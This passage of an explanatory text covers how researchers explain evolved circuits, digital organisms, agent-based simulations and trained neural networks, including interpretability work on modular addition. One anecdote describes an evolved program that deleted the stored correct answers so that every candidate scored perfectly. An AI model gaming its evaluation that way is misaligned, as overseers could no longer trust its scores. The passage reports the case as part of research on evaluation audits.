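The length of the run could matter. While nobody cheats, there is nobody to punish, so agents that would never punish do as well as the rest and can become more common by chance. Once there are enough of them, cheating becomes advantageous again. Full traces of Axelrod's five runs would have been accurate in every detail, but they would have stopped at generation 100.

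### Finding causes by comparing runs

The simplest way to find out which assumption matters is to change one and run the model again. This resembles delta debugging, except that it alters the model instead of the input. Because many models involve chance, each version needs many runs. Changing one assumption at a time can also miss assumptions that matter only together, just as disabling one transistor at a time can miss combined effects. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, as it does with climate models.

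Statistical debugging helps researchers to decide what to test. Computer scientists developed it to find bugs in ordinary programs, and Ross Gore and Paul Reynolds adapted it to simulations. It takes many runs, some with the surprising result and some without:

1. Write a test that recognises the surprising result.
2. Make the program record whether certain conditions occur in each run. Gore and Reynolds used conditions that adjust to the data, such as a variable rising more than one standard deviation above its average.
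3. For each condition, compare how often the surprise occurs in runs where the condition was true with how often it occurs in general.

Suppose a simulated market crashes in 20 of 100 runs:

| Condition | Runs where it was true | Crashes among them |
|---|---|---|
| a trader borrowed unusually heavily | 25 | 18 (72%) |
| the first trader to act was a buyer | 50 | 10 (20%) |
| prices halved within a day | 20 | 20 (100%) |

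The second condition makes no difference, so the researcher can ignore it. The third ranks highest, but it is only another description of the crash. The first looks promising, although heavy borrowing may just be common in markets that are about to crash for some other reason. Gore and Reynolds later used causal inference to reduce errors of this kind. The most direct check is to limit borrowing and run the market again.

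### Agents that run on language models

Anyone can look up the rule that Schelling's households follow. In the newest simulations, a large language model (LLM) instead decides what each agent does, based on a description of a person and their situation. This makes the agents more lifelike, but Larooij and Törnberg argue that it makes the simulation harder to explain, because nobody can say why an LLM gave a particular answer.

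Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, offer a partial solution. They treat the LLM as a given and test the effect of adding one sentence to every agent's description, such as one that makes households dislike being in a minority. They first predict the effect, then compare runs that include the sentence with runs set up the same way without it. They repeat the comparison with different LLMs and different wordings of the same idea.

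They tried 23 such rules in four simulated worlds. For 12 of them, the whole 90% interval for the effect lay on the predicted side of zero. In the segregation world, they measured how much faster white households left a neighbourhood than black ones. A dislike of being in a minority widened this gap most consistently, and a preference for integration narrowed it most clearly. In a world where people contributed to a common fund, different wordings of an aversion to inequality could push the result in opposite directions. Someone who had tested only one wording could easily have attributed to the idea an effect that came from the phrasing.

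The traces were useful for checking how a rule had worked. In a world about whether cooperation spreads from person to person, some rules changed contributions in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so contagion couldn't have caused the change. In a world about group polarisation, some rules led to more discussion without making the groups' opinions more extreme. Comparing runs with and without the rule would not have been enough to rule out contagion in the first world, since the rule did change the outcome. The comparison was still needed to show that the rule had any effect, because the traces don't contain the run without it.

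### What the list of moves leaves out

The full trace of the small Schelling board consists of a starting position and nine moves. It shows where every household went and, together with the rule, why each one left. Whether the trace explains the final pattern depends on what someone wants to know about that pattern.

Suppose they ask why the O households ended up on the left instead of the right. This happened because of the order in which we went through the board. The starting position looks the same when turned upside down, so if we had started from the bottom right for both households and empty cells, the final pattern would have been the same but upside down, with the X households on the left.

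If they ask why the groups separated instead of staying mixed, the order is irrelevant, because they separate just as completely either way. What matters is how many neighbours of its own group each household wants. If everyone wants only a third instead of a half, just four households move, and everyone is content with this:

```
O O X X
O X O X
X . . O
. X O .
```

Only 12 of the 23 pairs of neighbours are now alike. So the same nine moves need two different explanations, and each depends on a run that isn't in the trace. Grüne-Yanoff makes a similar point about the question "why did you shout?", which can mean "instead of whistling" or "instead of keeping quiet". He complains that people who build agent-based models seldom say which contrast they have in mind.

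Even the second explanation applies only to this board. On large boards where the two groups start out scattered at random, households that want only about a third of their neighbours to be like them usually still separate, and end up with well over half of their neighbours like them. Finding out how tolerant people must be for a town to stay mixed would require running many boards of different sizes and starting positions, or proving a result that holds for all of them.

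## Evolved circuits and programs: how far analysis has got

Schelling wrote the rule his households follow, and engineers gave every circuit in the 6502 a purpose. In artificial evolution, people decide only how to score the candidates, and nobody decides what any part is for, so the results might be much harder to explain than anything a person designed. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known test of this, an electronic circuit that Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the 1990s.

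### A circuit that tells two tones apart

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing bits into its memory. The chip is a grid of cells. Each cell takes signals from its four neighbours, combines them by a simple logical rule such as AND, and passes signals on. Thompson evolved a circuit in a corner of 10 by 10 cells, with one input and one output. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

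This is hard because a cell responds in less than five nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. An engineer would normally add a clock, a regular signal that sets when every part acts, or a component that charges slowly. Thompson allowed neither, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The settings of the 100 cells fit in 1,800 bits. The search went like this:

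1. Start with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string into the real chip, play five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and give a higher score the more the average output voltage differs between the tones.
3. Keep the best string unchanged and make 49 new ones from the better-scoring strings, with an average of 2.7 random changes each.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for 5,000 generations.

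None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, the best one did it perfectly, as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. The experiment took two to three weeks.

Thompson then looked for the cells that the circuit needed. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it (fixed its result at a constant 0 or 1), and left the clamp in place if the circuit worked as well as before. He finished the job by hand, because some clamps did too little damage for the program to detect. Only 32 cells had to stay unclamped. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet clamping any one of them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. He suspected that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

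The circuit was also sensitive to temperature. It worked perfectly over the roughly ten-degree range the chip had experienced during evolution. When Thompson warmed it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening, the frequencies at which the output switched moved up or down. When he loaded the same bits into another part of the same chip, the score fell by about 7%, although another 100 generations of evolution restored it. So the 1,800 bits that make up this system's code don't fully determine what it does. Its behaviour also depends on the silicon, and nobody had a detailed record of that.

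### Looking for the timer

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much deeper analysis. They began by drawing the 32 cells as a diagram of ordinary logic gates. This risked misrepresenting the circuit, which was full of loops in which a gate's output travels back to its own input. Without a clock, such loops may not produce clean 0s and 1s.

The diagram had three parts, A, B and C. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever either input is 0, and an OR gate outputs 1 whenever either input is 1. Because of gates like these, a high voltage at the circuit's input cuts every loop in parts A and B. Both parts settle at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds and stay there until the input drops. Part C, which supplies the output, contains a loop that can hold a constant value.

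The tones were square waves, which jump between high and low. Each high stretch lasted 500 microseconds (millionths of a second) at 1 kHz and 50 at 10 kHz. Thompson and Layzell noticed that the output changed only when a high stretch ended, so they sent single pulses, which the circuit had never received during evolution. A short pulse left the output high and a long one left it low. The right value appeared within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse.

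The circuit was therefore measuring the length of the pulse, although according to the diagram nothing in it changed during the pulse. Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe, so they tested it in several ways. A chip of this type uses more power when its voltages are changing, but during a pulse the power fell to its resting level. They also routed internal signals to the outside of the chip, one at a time. This sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working, and saw no activity during a pulse. In case extremely short pulses were circulating unseen, they built a detector from two of the chip's cells, but it detected none.

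Next they simulated the circuit with many different delays and stray electrical effects, but the simulation never distinguished the pulses. Neither did a version they built from separate chips. The timing therefore had to depend on some property of the FPGA not shown in the logic diagram.

Thompson and Layzell next examined the circuit's earliest ancestor in the run that responded to frequency. After each pulse its output oscillated at one of two speeds, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the slower speed. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams, and the mutations between them had changed only details such as the source of an input that a cell didn't use.

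Thompson and Layzell saw similar oscillations in part A of the final circuit, and could now describe most of the mechanism:

1. During a pulse the loops stand still, but the length of the pulse affects the physical state from which part A will start.
2. When the pulse ends, part A begins to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation depend on that state.
3. Parts B and C turn this brief difference into a steady high or low output, which C mostly maintains until the next pulse ends.

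A simulation reproduced the way B and C use the oscillation. This mechanism works only if the signals from A arrive at exactly the right moments. The grey cells all lie on or next to the paths of those signals, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells. The grey cells therefore fine-tune the delays.

Thompson and Layzell did not find out how a static circuit stores the length of a pulse. They ruled out hidden activity, heat from the chip itself, and metastability, in which a gate's output lingers between 0 and 1. They guessed that an unknown stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse, but they couldn't confirm it.

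By 1999 Thompson and Layzell knew what the grey cells were for and how most of the circuit worked, though people often tell the story as if nobody ever found out. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of anecdotes, Lehman, Clune and colleagues attribute the effect of the disconnected cells to "some type of subtle electromagnetic coupling" and explain no further. Such coupling may be how a grey cell alters a delay. Thompson and Layzell could also tell engineers whether the circuit might suddenly fail after months of good service. Faults that build up over time are very unlikely, because every high stretch of the input resets the circuit's logic to the same state.

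The explanation of this circuit is incomplete for a practical reason. A full trace would have to record physical quantities inside the silicon, and attaching anything to the circuit could stop it working.

Other researchers could not easily continue the work, because the manufacturer stopped making the chip and later chips had secret formats for their configuration bits. Engineers eventually worked out the format of a newer chip, the Lattice iCE40. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used it to evolve a circuit that produces pulses at a chosen rate. They loaded the circuit into three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the circuit's frequency enormously before the output dropped to zero, and the circuit recovered when the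 chip cooled. These results show that evolved circuits can depend on an individual chip even with modern hardware. They don't show what stored the pulse length in Thompson's circuit. Whitley and colleagues were still trying to evolve another tone discriminator when they wrote the paper.

### Programs with a complete ancestry

Avida is a software environment in which small programs, called digital organisms, copy themselves with occasional errors. They run on simulated processors, so there is no hidden physical state, and the experimenter can record every instruction and every ancestor.

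Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), used Avida to study how evolution produces a complicated ability. They chose a function called EQU, which compares two 32-digit binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits match. The only logical instruction available was "nand", which gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. It takes at least five nands to calculate EQU. Here is one way to do it for a pair of digits a and b:

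| a | b | c = a nand b | d = a nand c | e = b nand c | f = d nand e | f nand f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A program must also fetch the numbers, store intermediate results and output the answer. The shortest program the researchers could write had 19 instructions.

Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but do no logic. Programs that performed any of nine logical functions ran faster and so could leave more offspring, with the largest reward for EQU. The researchers then changed which functions earned a reward:

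| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| all nine | 50 | 23 |
| all except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| only EQU | 50 | 0 |

This is a good causal explanation of why EQU evolved. It evolved because simpler functions were also rewarded, although none of those rewards was individually necessary. The populations that failed went through an average of 21.5 million different programs, compared with 12.2 million in the populations with all nine rewards, so they didn't fail because they tried fewer possibilities.

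Lenski and colleagues also traced one successful population back to its first ancestor. Counting only the generations in which a program differed from its parent, EQU appeared at step 111. Of the 111 steps, 45 were improvements, 48 made no difference and 18 were harmful. Step 110 destroyed a simpler function and more than halved the program's fitness (its expected rate of reproduction). Only two programs ever had this version of the code, and one more mutation to it produced EQU.

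The harmful mutation might have come before such a good one only by chance. To find out, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first program that could do EQU. The program could no longer do EQU, so the mutation was necessary in that program. In three of the 23 populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier.

Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, consider this less surprising than it may seem. A mutation that reduces fitness by a fraction s lasts for about 1/s generations, so one that halves fitness lasts for about two. Each time an instruction is copied in Avida, the chance that it changes into one particular other instruction is about one in 10,000. Among 3,600 programs, a particular harmful mutation therefore arises about once every three generations. The chance that a particular second mutation joins it before it dies out is about two in 10,000. Such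 a pair therefore arises roughly once every 14,000 generations, and the experiment lasted for nearly 16,000 generations of the original program. Most living things have much lower mutation rates, which makes such pairs far less likely.

Barton and Zuidema also argue that, because the computer holds the entire evolutionary history, people should be able to understand it quantitatively, for instance by predicting how long EQU will take to appear. Lenski and colleagues explained how one population evolved EQU, but they had no theory that would have predicted 23 successes rather than 10 or 40.

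To learn how the program worked, the researchers replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with a blank. EQU needed 35 of them, and simpler functions also needed 22 of those 35, so the program has no separate EQU section. Like tests on single transistors, these tests miss parts that can replace each other. This is why one of the 23 programs seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the shortest handwritten version.

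### A program that counts its steps

*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) explains an evolved Avida program one instruction at a time. Programs earned a reward for following a winding trail of food and lost some of it for stepping off. They could sense whether their current cell contained food, a signal to turn, or nothing, but they couldn't sense the next cell. The researchers therefore assumed that the best program would take one step past the end of the trail and stop. In one of 50 populations, however, a program evolved that followed trails with right turns to the end and went back without ever stepping off.

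A trace of the 185-instruction program's run showed that the important part was a loop of 16 instructions, at positions 117 to 132. The instruction at position 128 stores its own position, 128, in one register. A second register starts at 1 and goes up by one with each program step. The loop ends when the two numbers match, after 127 steps.

The right-turn trails used during evolution all had 127 steps left after the third turn. The program therefore contains the length of the trail, but only as the position of an instruction. Around generation 9,625 in its ancestry, a mutation inserted one instruction before the loop, which moved the crucial instruction to position 128. The result was the first program in its line that could follow both left-turn and right-turn trails.

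This mechanism also explains the program's failures. When the researchers lengthened a right-turn trail, the program turned back before the end. On a longer, unfamiliar trail, the pattern of turns at the start didn't trigger the counting properly. The program reached the end but never left the loop, so it couldn't copy itself.

Grabowski and colleagues also replaced instructions with blanks. The instruction that adds one to the count seemed unnecessary on right-turn trails, where the counting takes place, but essential on left-turn trails. The reason is visible in the trace. Without that instruction, the program misses a turn on a right-turn trail and wanders off, but it still leaves the loop by another route and copies itself, which was enough to pass the test. On left-turn trails, the loop instead turns the program four times on the spot, which compensates for four more turns later in the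 code. Without the instruction, this turning never ends. From the test results alone, someone could easily have concluded that the instruction had nothing to do with counting.

### How researchers found the causes of other surprises

Lehman and colleagues selected 32 anecdotes from the 90 that researchers had sent them. In one, researchers were using evolution to repair faulty programs, and scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in text files. Many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but when the researchers read the code, the programs were still clearly broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare, the scoring program gave every candidate full marks. The other candidates' code could not explain their scores, because the cause was another program's change to their shared environment.

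In another case, reviewers of an Avida paper noticed that the results fell into two groups. The researchers then found that programs in one group were about twice as long as those in the other. An Avida program normally copies one instruction, checks whether it was the last, and repeats. A mutation had added a second copying instruction before the check, which doubles the offspring's length, but only if the original length is odd. A five-instruction program, for example, copies 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 5 and 1. The program checks only the latest instruction, number 1, so it continues copying with 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, and stops with an offspring of ten instructions.

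The third example is a simulated swimming creature with a small fin on its back that had no obvious use. The researchers found the reason for the fin by studying the creature's ancestors. It began as a large block that was added at random very early on and later got in the way. Mutations could shrink or move body parts but couldn't remove them, so the block shrank to the minimum size and moved to where it did least harm. Someone who studied only the finished creature might have kept looking for the fin's purpose.

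Lehman and colleagues also include a surprise that they could not explain. An evolved player of the video game Q*bert found a sequence of moves after which the platforms blink and the score keeps rising, to nearly a million points. The game is a small program, so somebody could probably find the cause by tracing it. We can't use the collection to estimate how often researchers find the cause of a surprise, because people are more likely to send in surprises they can explain.

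### Where self-copying programs came from

The programs in Avida descend from one that a person wrote. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes instead. Its "soup" contained 131,072 strings of 64 bytes, and only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions. In each round, the computer paired the strings at random, joined each pair, ran the result as a program and separated the halves. A string could overwrite itself or its partner, but there was no score or reward. Within 16,000 rounds, strings that copied themselves had taken over the soup in 40% of runs.

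The core of one of these programs is a loop of three instructions, `{.>`. The first moves the writing position one place left, the second copies a byte there, and the third moves the reading position one place right. The loop therefore copies the program backwards, but the copy also works because the program is a palindrome.

The researchers tagged every byte with when and where it had entered the soup, so that they could trace the origin of the first self-copying program in one run. Whenever a program copied a byte, the computer copied its tag too. The run began with about eight million different tags, and their number dropped suddenly when a few took over. The researchers followed those few tags back to the string in which the first self-copying program appeared, at about round 2,355, and identified the copying events that had assembled it.

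They also asked why such programs arise. Self-copying programs took over only 3 of 1,000 soups within 128 rounds, which suggested that the starting bytes seldom contained one that would spread. With random mutation turned off and the pairings fixed in advance, self-copying programs still took over about half of the soups within 16,000 rounds. The researchers concluded that these programs came mostly from strings modifying themselves and each other.

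Two years later, a Google team that included two of the original researchers revised this conclusion. The earlier study could recognise self-copying programs only once they had taken over. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had a test for individual programs, which runs a string repeatedly with random partners and checks how many of its bytes survive. They counted how many programs they had to test, on average, before the first one passed:

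| Where the programs came from | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| a soup of interacting strings | 5 million |
| random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| random bytes, in the proportions that the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| the same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can place the reading and writing positions exactly one string apart. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find self-copying programs, although they need it to spread. This correction is limited, because the fastest methods relied on people's knowledge of what such a program needs, and completely random bytes did worse than the soup. The new results also don't change the history of the 2024 run, since the tags show how that particular program came together. Tracing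 one program to its origin didn't establish why such programs appear in general, so the researchers had to compare different ways of producing them.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, made such comparisons by changing the programming language. Their strings were 32 bytes long and used the instructions of the Z80, a real processor. Strings that solved a mathematical problem got more chances to interact. The first self-copying programs to dominate moved two bytes at a time, using a long chain of instructions that filled the whole string. As these programs spread, the number of solved problems fell. Later programs copied a whole block with a single instruction, LDIR, so copying needed only a few bytes and left room for solving problems.

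When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and two related instructions from the language, programs with an explicit copying loop took over, but much more slowly. Programs using LDIR still took over when the researchers kept LDIR and removed the problems, though later. They concluded that the problems sped up the change but were not its only cause. They also found that programs using LDIR survive mutation better, which helps to explain why they take over even without problems to solve.

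### Code that language models evolve

Random mutation tends to produce code that no programmer would write. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, instead uses a large language model to suggest the changes. Each candidate solution is a program, which an automatic evaluator scores (*Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, 2026). *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source framework of the same kind.

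Such a system can produce code that people can read, which removes one obstacle to explaining it. But readable code may still contain choices that nobody can justify. Suppose a system evolves this rule for choosing which computer should run a new job:

```
score = free_memory - 3 * abs(free_memory - free_processor)
```

The rule clearly favours computers with plenty of free memory and avoids those that have much more of one resource than the other. But the number 3 may be there only because 2 and 4 scored slightly worse on the test jobs. Running the rule with other numbers would show whether the choice matters.

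Good records also help explain evolved programs. *AgenticEvolve* (2026), which uses language-model agents that also design and run experiments, comes with an archive of the source code for every version used in its experiments, records of the runs, and audits of access to the evaluation. Such an audit might have caught the program that deleted the files of correct answers. With the earlier versions of an evolved program, people can find the change that raised its score and test it separately, but they still can't tell from the code why the language model suggested it.

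### Whether having a designer makes the difference

Thompson's circuit is harder to explain than an ordinary chip mainly because he removed the clock, a restriction that engineers normally accept. A clock gives every voltage time to settle at 0 or 1 before anything depends on it, so designers can ignore most of the physics. Without one, the circuit could use the physics, and the explanation had to include it. Designed systems can have the same problem, since OpenAI's engineers could not explain their faulty processor from the code either. In both cases the investigators lacked access to a physical state that affected the behaviour.

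Evolved systems have an advantage over handwritten software if somebody has kept their ancestors. The author of a strange line in old handwritten software may have left years ago without recording the reason for it. Lenski and colleagues, however, could undo the exact mutation that made EQU possible and see what happened. For Thompson's circuit, the ancestors narrowed the search, although the explanation of the final mechanism remained incomplete.

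The lack of a designer has more effect on whether the parts have separate roles. Engineers usually give each part one job so that they can understand it on its own, but evolution has no such requirement. The majority-finding automata turned out to have particles with definite functions, but Wolfram could see no comparable parts in most of his mutated automata. The step-counting program lies in between. People can explain it completely, but only by following one loop that does different things on different trails and depends on how many instructions come before it. They might not be able to follow a much larger program with as many overlaps. Grabowski and colleagues had only 185 instructions to read, and Thompson and Layzell had only 32 cells to study.

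## Trained neural networks: reading a mechanism from the weights

A large language model has billions of weights, too many for a person to read one by one. It is still easier to study than Thompson's circuit in one respect, because it has no hidden physical state. A researcher can save every weight, record every number the network calculates while producing an answer, change any of these values and run the network again. But training produced the weights, and none of them is labelled with its purpose.

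Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out from a network's weights what method it uses. They work on the assumption that there usually is one, while Wolfram expects trained systems to have no general narrative explanation. The best evidence for the researchers' view comes from a network that can do only one kind of calculation.

### A network that learned to add

Modular addition works like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 5 is 3 because the count starts again after 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues used the numbers 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

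The network soon got all the training sums right but still did badly on sums it had not seen, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its score on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100%. This is surprising because a network that makes no mistakes in training seems to have nothing left to learn. Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them "grokking".

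The method that Nanda and colleagues found in the weights uses trigonometry. It works like a dial with 113 marks and a hand that moves 14 marks for every unit. For the number 100, the hand moves 1,400 marks, or twelve full turns plus 44 marks. For 50, it ends at mark 22. Adding 44 and 22 gives mark 66, which is also where the hand ends for 37, the correct answer to 100 + 50 modulo 113.

The network represents each position on the dial by the sine and cosine of an angle. It combines the two turns with the trigonometric formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for the sine. It then scores each answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's mark and mark 66, so mark 66 itself scores 1.

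One dial isn't enough, because the number 45 ends at mark 65 and scores 0.998. The network therefore uses five dials, whose hands move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 marks per unit, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, three of the possible answers to 100 + 50 score as follows:

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
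| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

The real network gives some dials a little more weight than others, but the correct answer is still the only one that matches all five exactly.

A regular pattern in the weights might be a by-product, like the rhythms in the 6502 processor, so Nanda and colleagues tested their account by interfering with the network. Removing any one of the five dials from the final scores made the network's answers much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. They also replaced the output of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with short trigonometric formulas. This raised the loss by only 3%, and the network got as many sums right as before.

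Knowing the mechanism let them explain the jump. They measured how well the network did at points throughout its training, both with only the five dials and without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network just memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, the trigonometric method gradually took over on the training sums, though the test score hardly changed. The score rose sharply only after that, as the memorised answers disappeared. This happened because of weight decay, a training rule that constantly pulls all the weights towards zero and so favours the trigonometric method, which needs smaller weights than a memorised list. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the network never made the jump.

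A log of the test score would have shown almost no change for thousands of passes. Nanda and colleagues could explain why the improvement looked sudden, but had no theory to predict when it would happen.

### What later work corrected

Small changes to the network's design can produce a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied a version that always gives both numbers equal attention, which makes it harder to multiply sines and cosines. This version instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. Both pairs add up to 6, so the sum can be worked out from the direction.

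This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 12 and 6 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the sums differ. Using several dials helps, because numbers that are opposite on one dial are usually not opposite on another. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one dial and 91.4% with three.

Both accounts described what goes into the layer of neurons and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained this step for the midpoint method in *Modular addition without black-boxes*. Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve, with an error of 3–5%.

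McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods are versions of a single, more abstract one. In both, a neuron responds to a group of answers that lie close together on its dial, and the correct answer is the number that belongs to the right group on every dial. So whether the two networks do the same thing depends on how detailed the description is.

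*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains where the dials come from. It proves, for a simpler network, that several step sizes compete inside each neuron during training, and that the one that starts out strongest and best aligned wins. The random starting weights therefore determine which dials the network ends up with.

Networks that learn modular multiplication looked much messier than those that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the analysis, which used dials suited to addition. The network turns multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. For example, when only remainders after division by 7 matter, 2 and 6 can be treated as powers of 3, because 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves 6. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which leaves 5, the same remainder as 2 × 6 = 12. Wolfram's arrays might likewise look less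 messy under the right analysis.

### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Experts had considered the explanation complete before Yip and colleagues filled the gap in it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test that depends less on judgement. Someone who wants to prove that a network gives the right answer for at least 95% of its inputs can try every input without understanding the network, but the proof will be enormous. If they know how the network works, they can deal with many inputs at once. A good explanation should therefore allow a short proof of a minimum accuracy close to the network's real accuracy.

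They tried this on 151 small networks trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks pay about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the one below it, and then copy whichever gets the most. Here are three of the 102 kinds of proof they wrote:

| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| nothing about how the network works | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
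| the network's separate pathways, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| the attention pattern as well | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee drops because the weights also contain many small irregularities that fit no pattern. In practice these largely cancel out, but a proof has to cover the worst case unless it shows why they cancel. If a hundred irregularities can each shift a score by 0.01 in either direction, the total shift will typically be about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for 1. Yip and colleagues likewise could guarantee only that the error of their rectangles was below 48–70%, when the real error was 3–5%.

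Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such noise doesn't build up. If so, Wolfram is right about part of what these networks do. That part is small, though, because the explanation covers how the network finds the largest number, and the noise rarely makes the answer wrong. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) avoids worst cases by estimating only average performance, in line with the matching sampling principle. For wide networks with random weights, working from the structure does better than running them on random inputs.

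Short proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. Two groups had published conflicting accounts of how networks learned to combine two reorderings of five objects into one. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not derive a useful accuracy guarantee from either account. Their own account, which combines elements of both, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, and computing the guarantee was three times faster than trying every input. More than half of the networks still had no such guarantee, even though mathematicians understand the task completely.

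### When many explanations fit

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network has one correct explanation that interpretability researchers' tests will identify, as those researchers usually assume. They used networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One had two layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every circuit in it, meaning every part of the network that links the inputs to the output, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own.

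They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. For instance, a network might compute "a or b, but not both" or the equivalent "a without b, or b without a". Circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, giving more than 45,000 explanations for a network with six hidden neurons.

Starting with a possible mechanism and then looking for it in the network didn't produce a single explanation either. The researchers took two ways of building XOR out of gates and looked for neurons that behaved like those gates, even when their values were replaced with values from a different input. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each way of building it. The typical number of circuit interpretations grew with network size, from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five. It fell when one network had to learn several functions at once, much as more demanding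 goals left simpler programs in Wolfram's experiments.

This is strong evidence that more than one explanation can pass the usual tests, but weaker evidence that networks have no mechanism. XOR has only four input combinations, so a description can easily fit all of them by luck, whereas the account of the modular-addition network had to fit 12,769 sums. A circuit that still works after the rest of the network is removed may also not be what the whole network relies on. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests that would require an explanation to account for the parts it leaves out.

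Some of the ambiguity might remain after every possible test. Méloux and colleagues mention that classical mechanics has two formulations, which assume different basic quantities but predict the same motions. If two explanations of a network predicted the same effect for every possible change to it, no experiment could show which one was correct, but either could be used to answer every question about what caused what.

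### What researchers can explain in large language models

Nobody can list all the circuits in a large language model, but researchers have found similar problems in these models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, searches with different inputs find circuits that have different parts but do the same job. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the small groups of neurons that seemed responsible for an answer. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

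Retraining a model can also change its mechanism. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten training runs of one language model, looking at its attention heads, the units that move information between words. The resulting networks were about equally accurate, but some did the same task with one head, some with two, and others with at least three.

Choosing the right units for describing a circuit is also hard. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of a model's large components are nearly the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits made of single neurons change from one example of a task to the next.

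Many researchers therefore build units of their own. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, replaces part of the model with a much larger set of "features". Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can name. For a single prompt, the method draws a graph of how strongly each feature affected the others and the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento.

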